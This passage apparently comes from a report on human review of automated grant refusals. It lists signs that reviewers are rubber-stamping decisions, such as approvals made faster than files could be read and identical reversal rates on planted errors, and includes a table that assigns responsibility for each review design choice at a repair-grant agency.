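A review is probably failing if officials approve files faster than they could read them, or if approvals speed up whenever the backlog grows. Other warning signs are blank or copied reasons in the log, and appeals that often succeed on evidence the reviewer already had. The same override reason appearing month after month is also a warning, because it means nobody is repairing the rule. The clearest sign comes from the test with planted errors, where reviewers who reverse wrong and right refusals at the same rate, say 10%, can't tell the two apart.

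Each of these failures should lead to the person who made the relevant choice. The table assigns the choices for the repair-grant agency.

| Choice | Who answers for it | What they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Which refusals get a review | The agency's director | Error rates for reviewed and unreviewed cases |
| What the reviewer sees | The software firm for what the screen can show, the agency for what it accepts | Tests of reviewers' accuracy with that screen |
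| Whether she judges first | The head of the review team | Results with and without a first judgement |
| Time for each file | The manager who sets the quota | Timings of complete checks |
| Who may override | The agency's director | Written authority, and overrides that took effect |
| A single approval or override | The reviewer, if she had the file, the time and the authority | Her reason |
| Repeated errors and the rule itself | The person or body that approved the rule | What reviewers reported, and what changed as a result |
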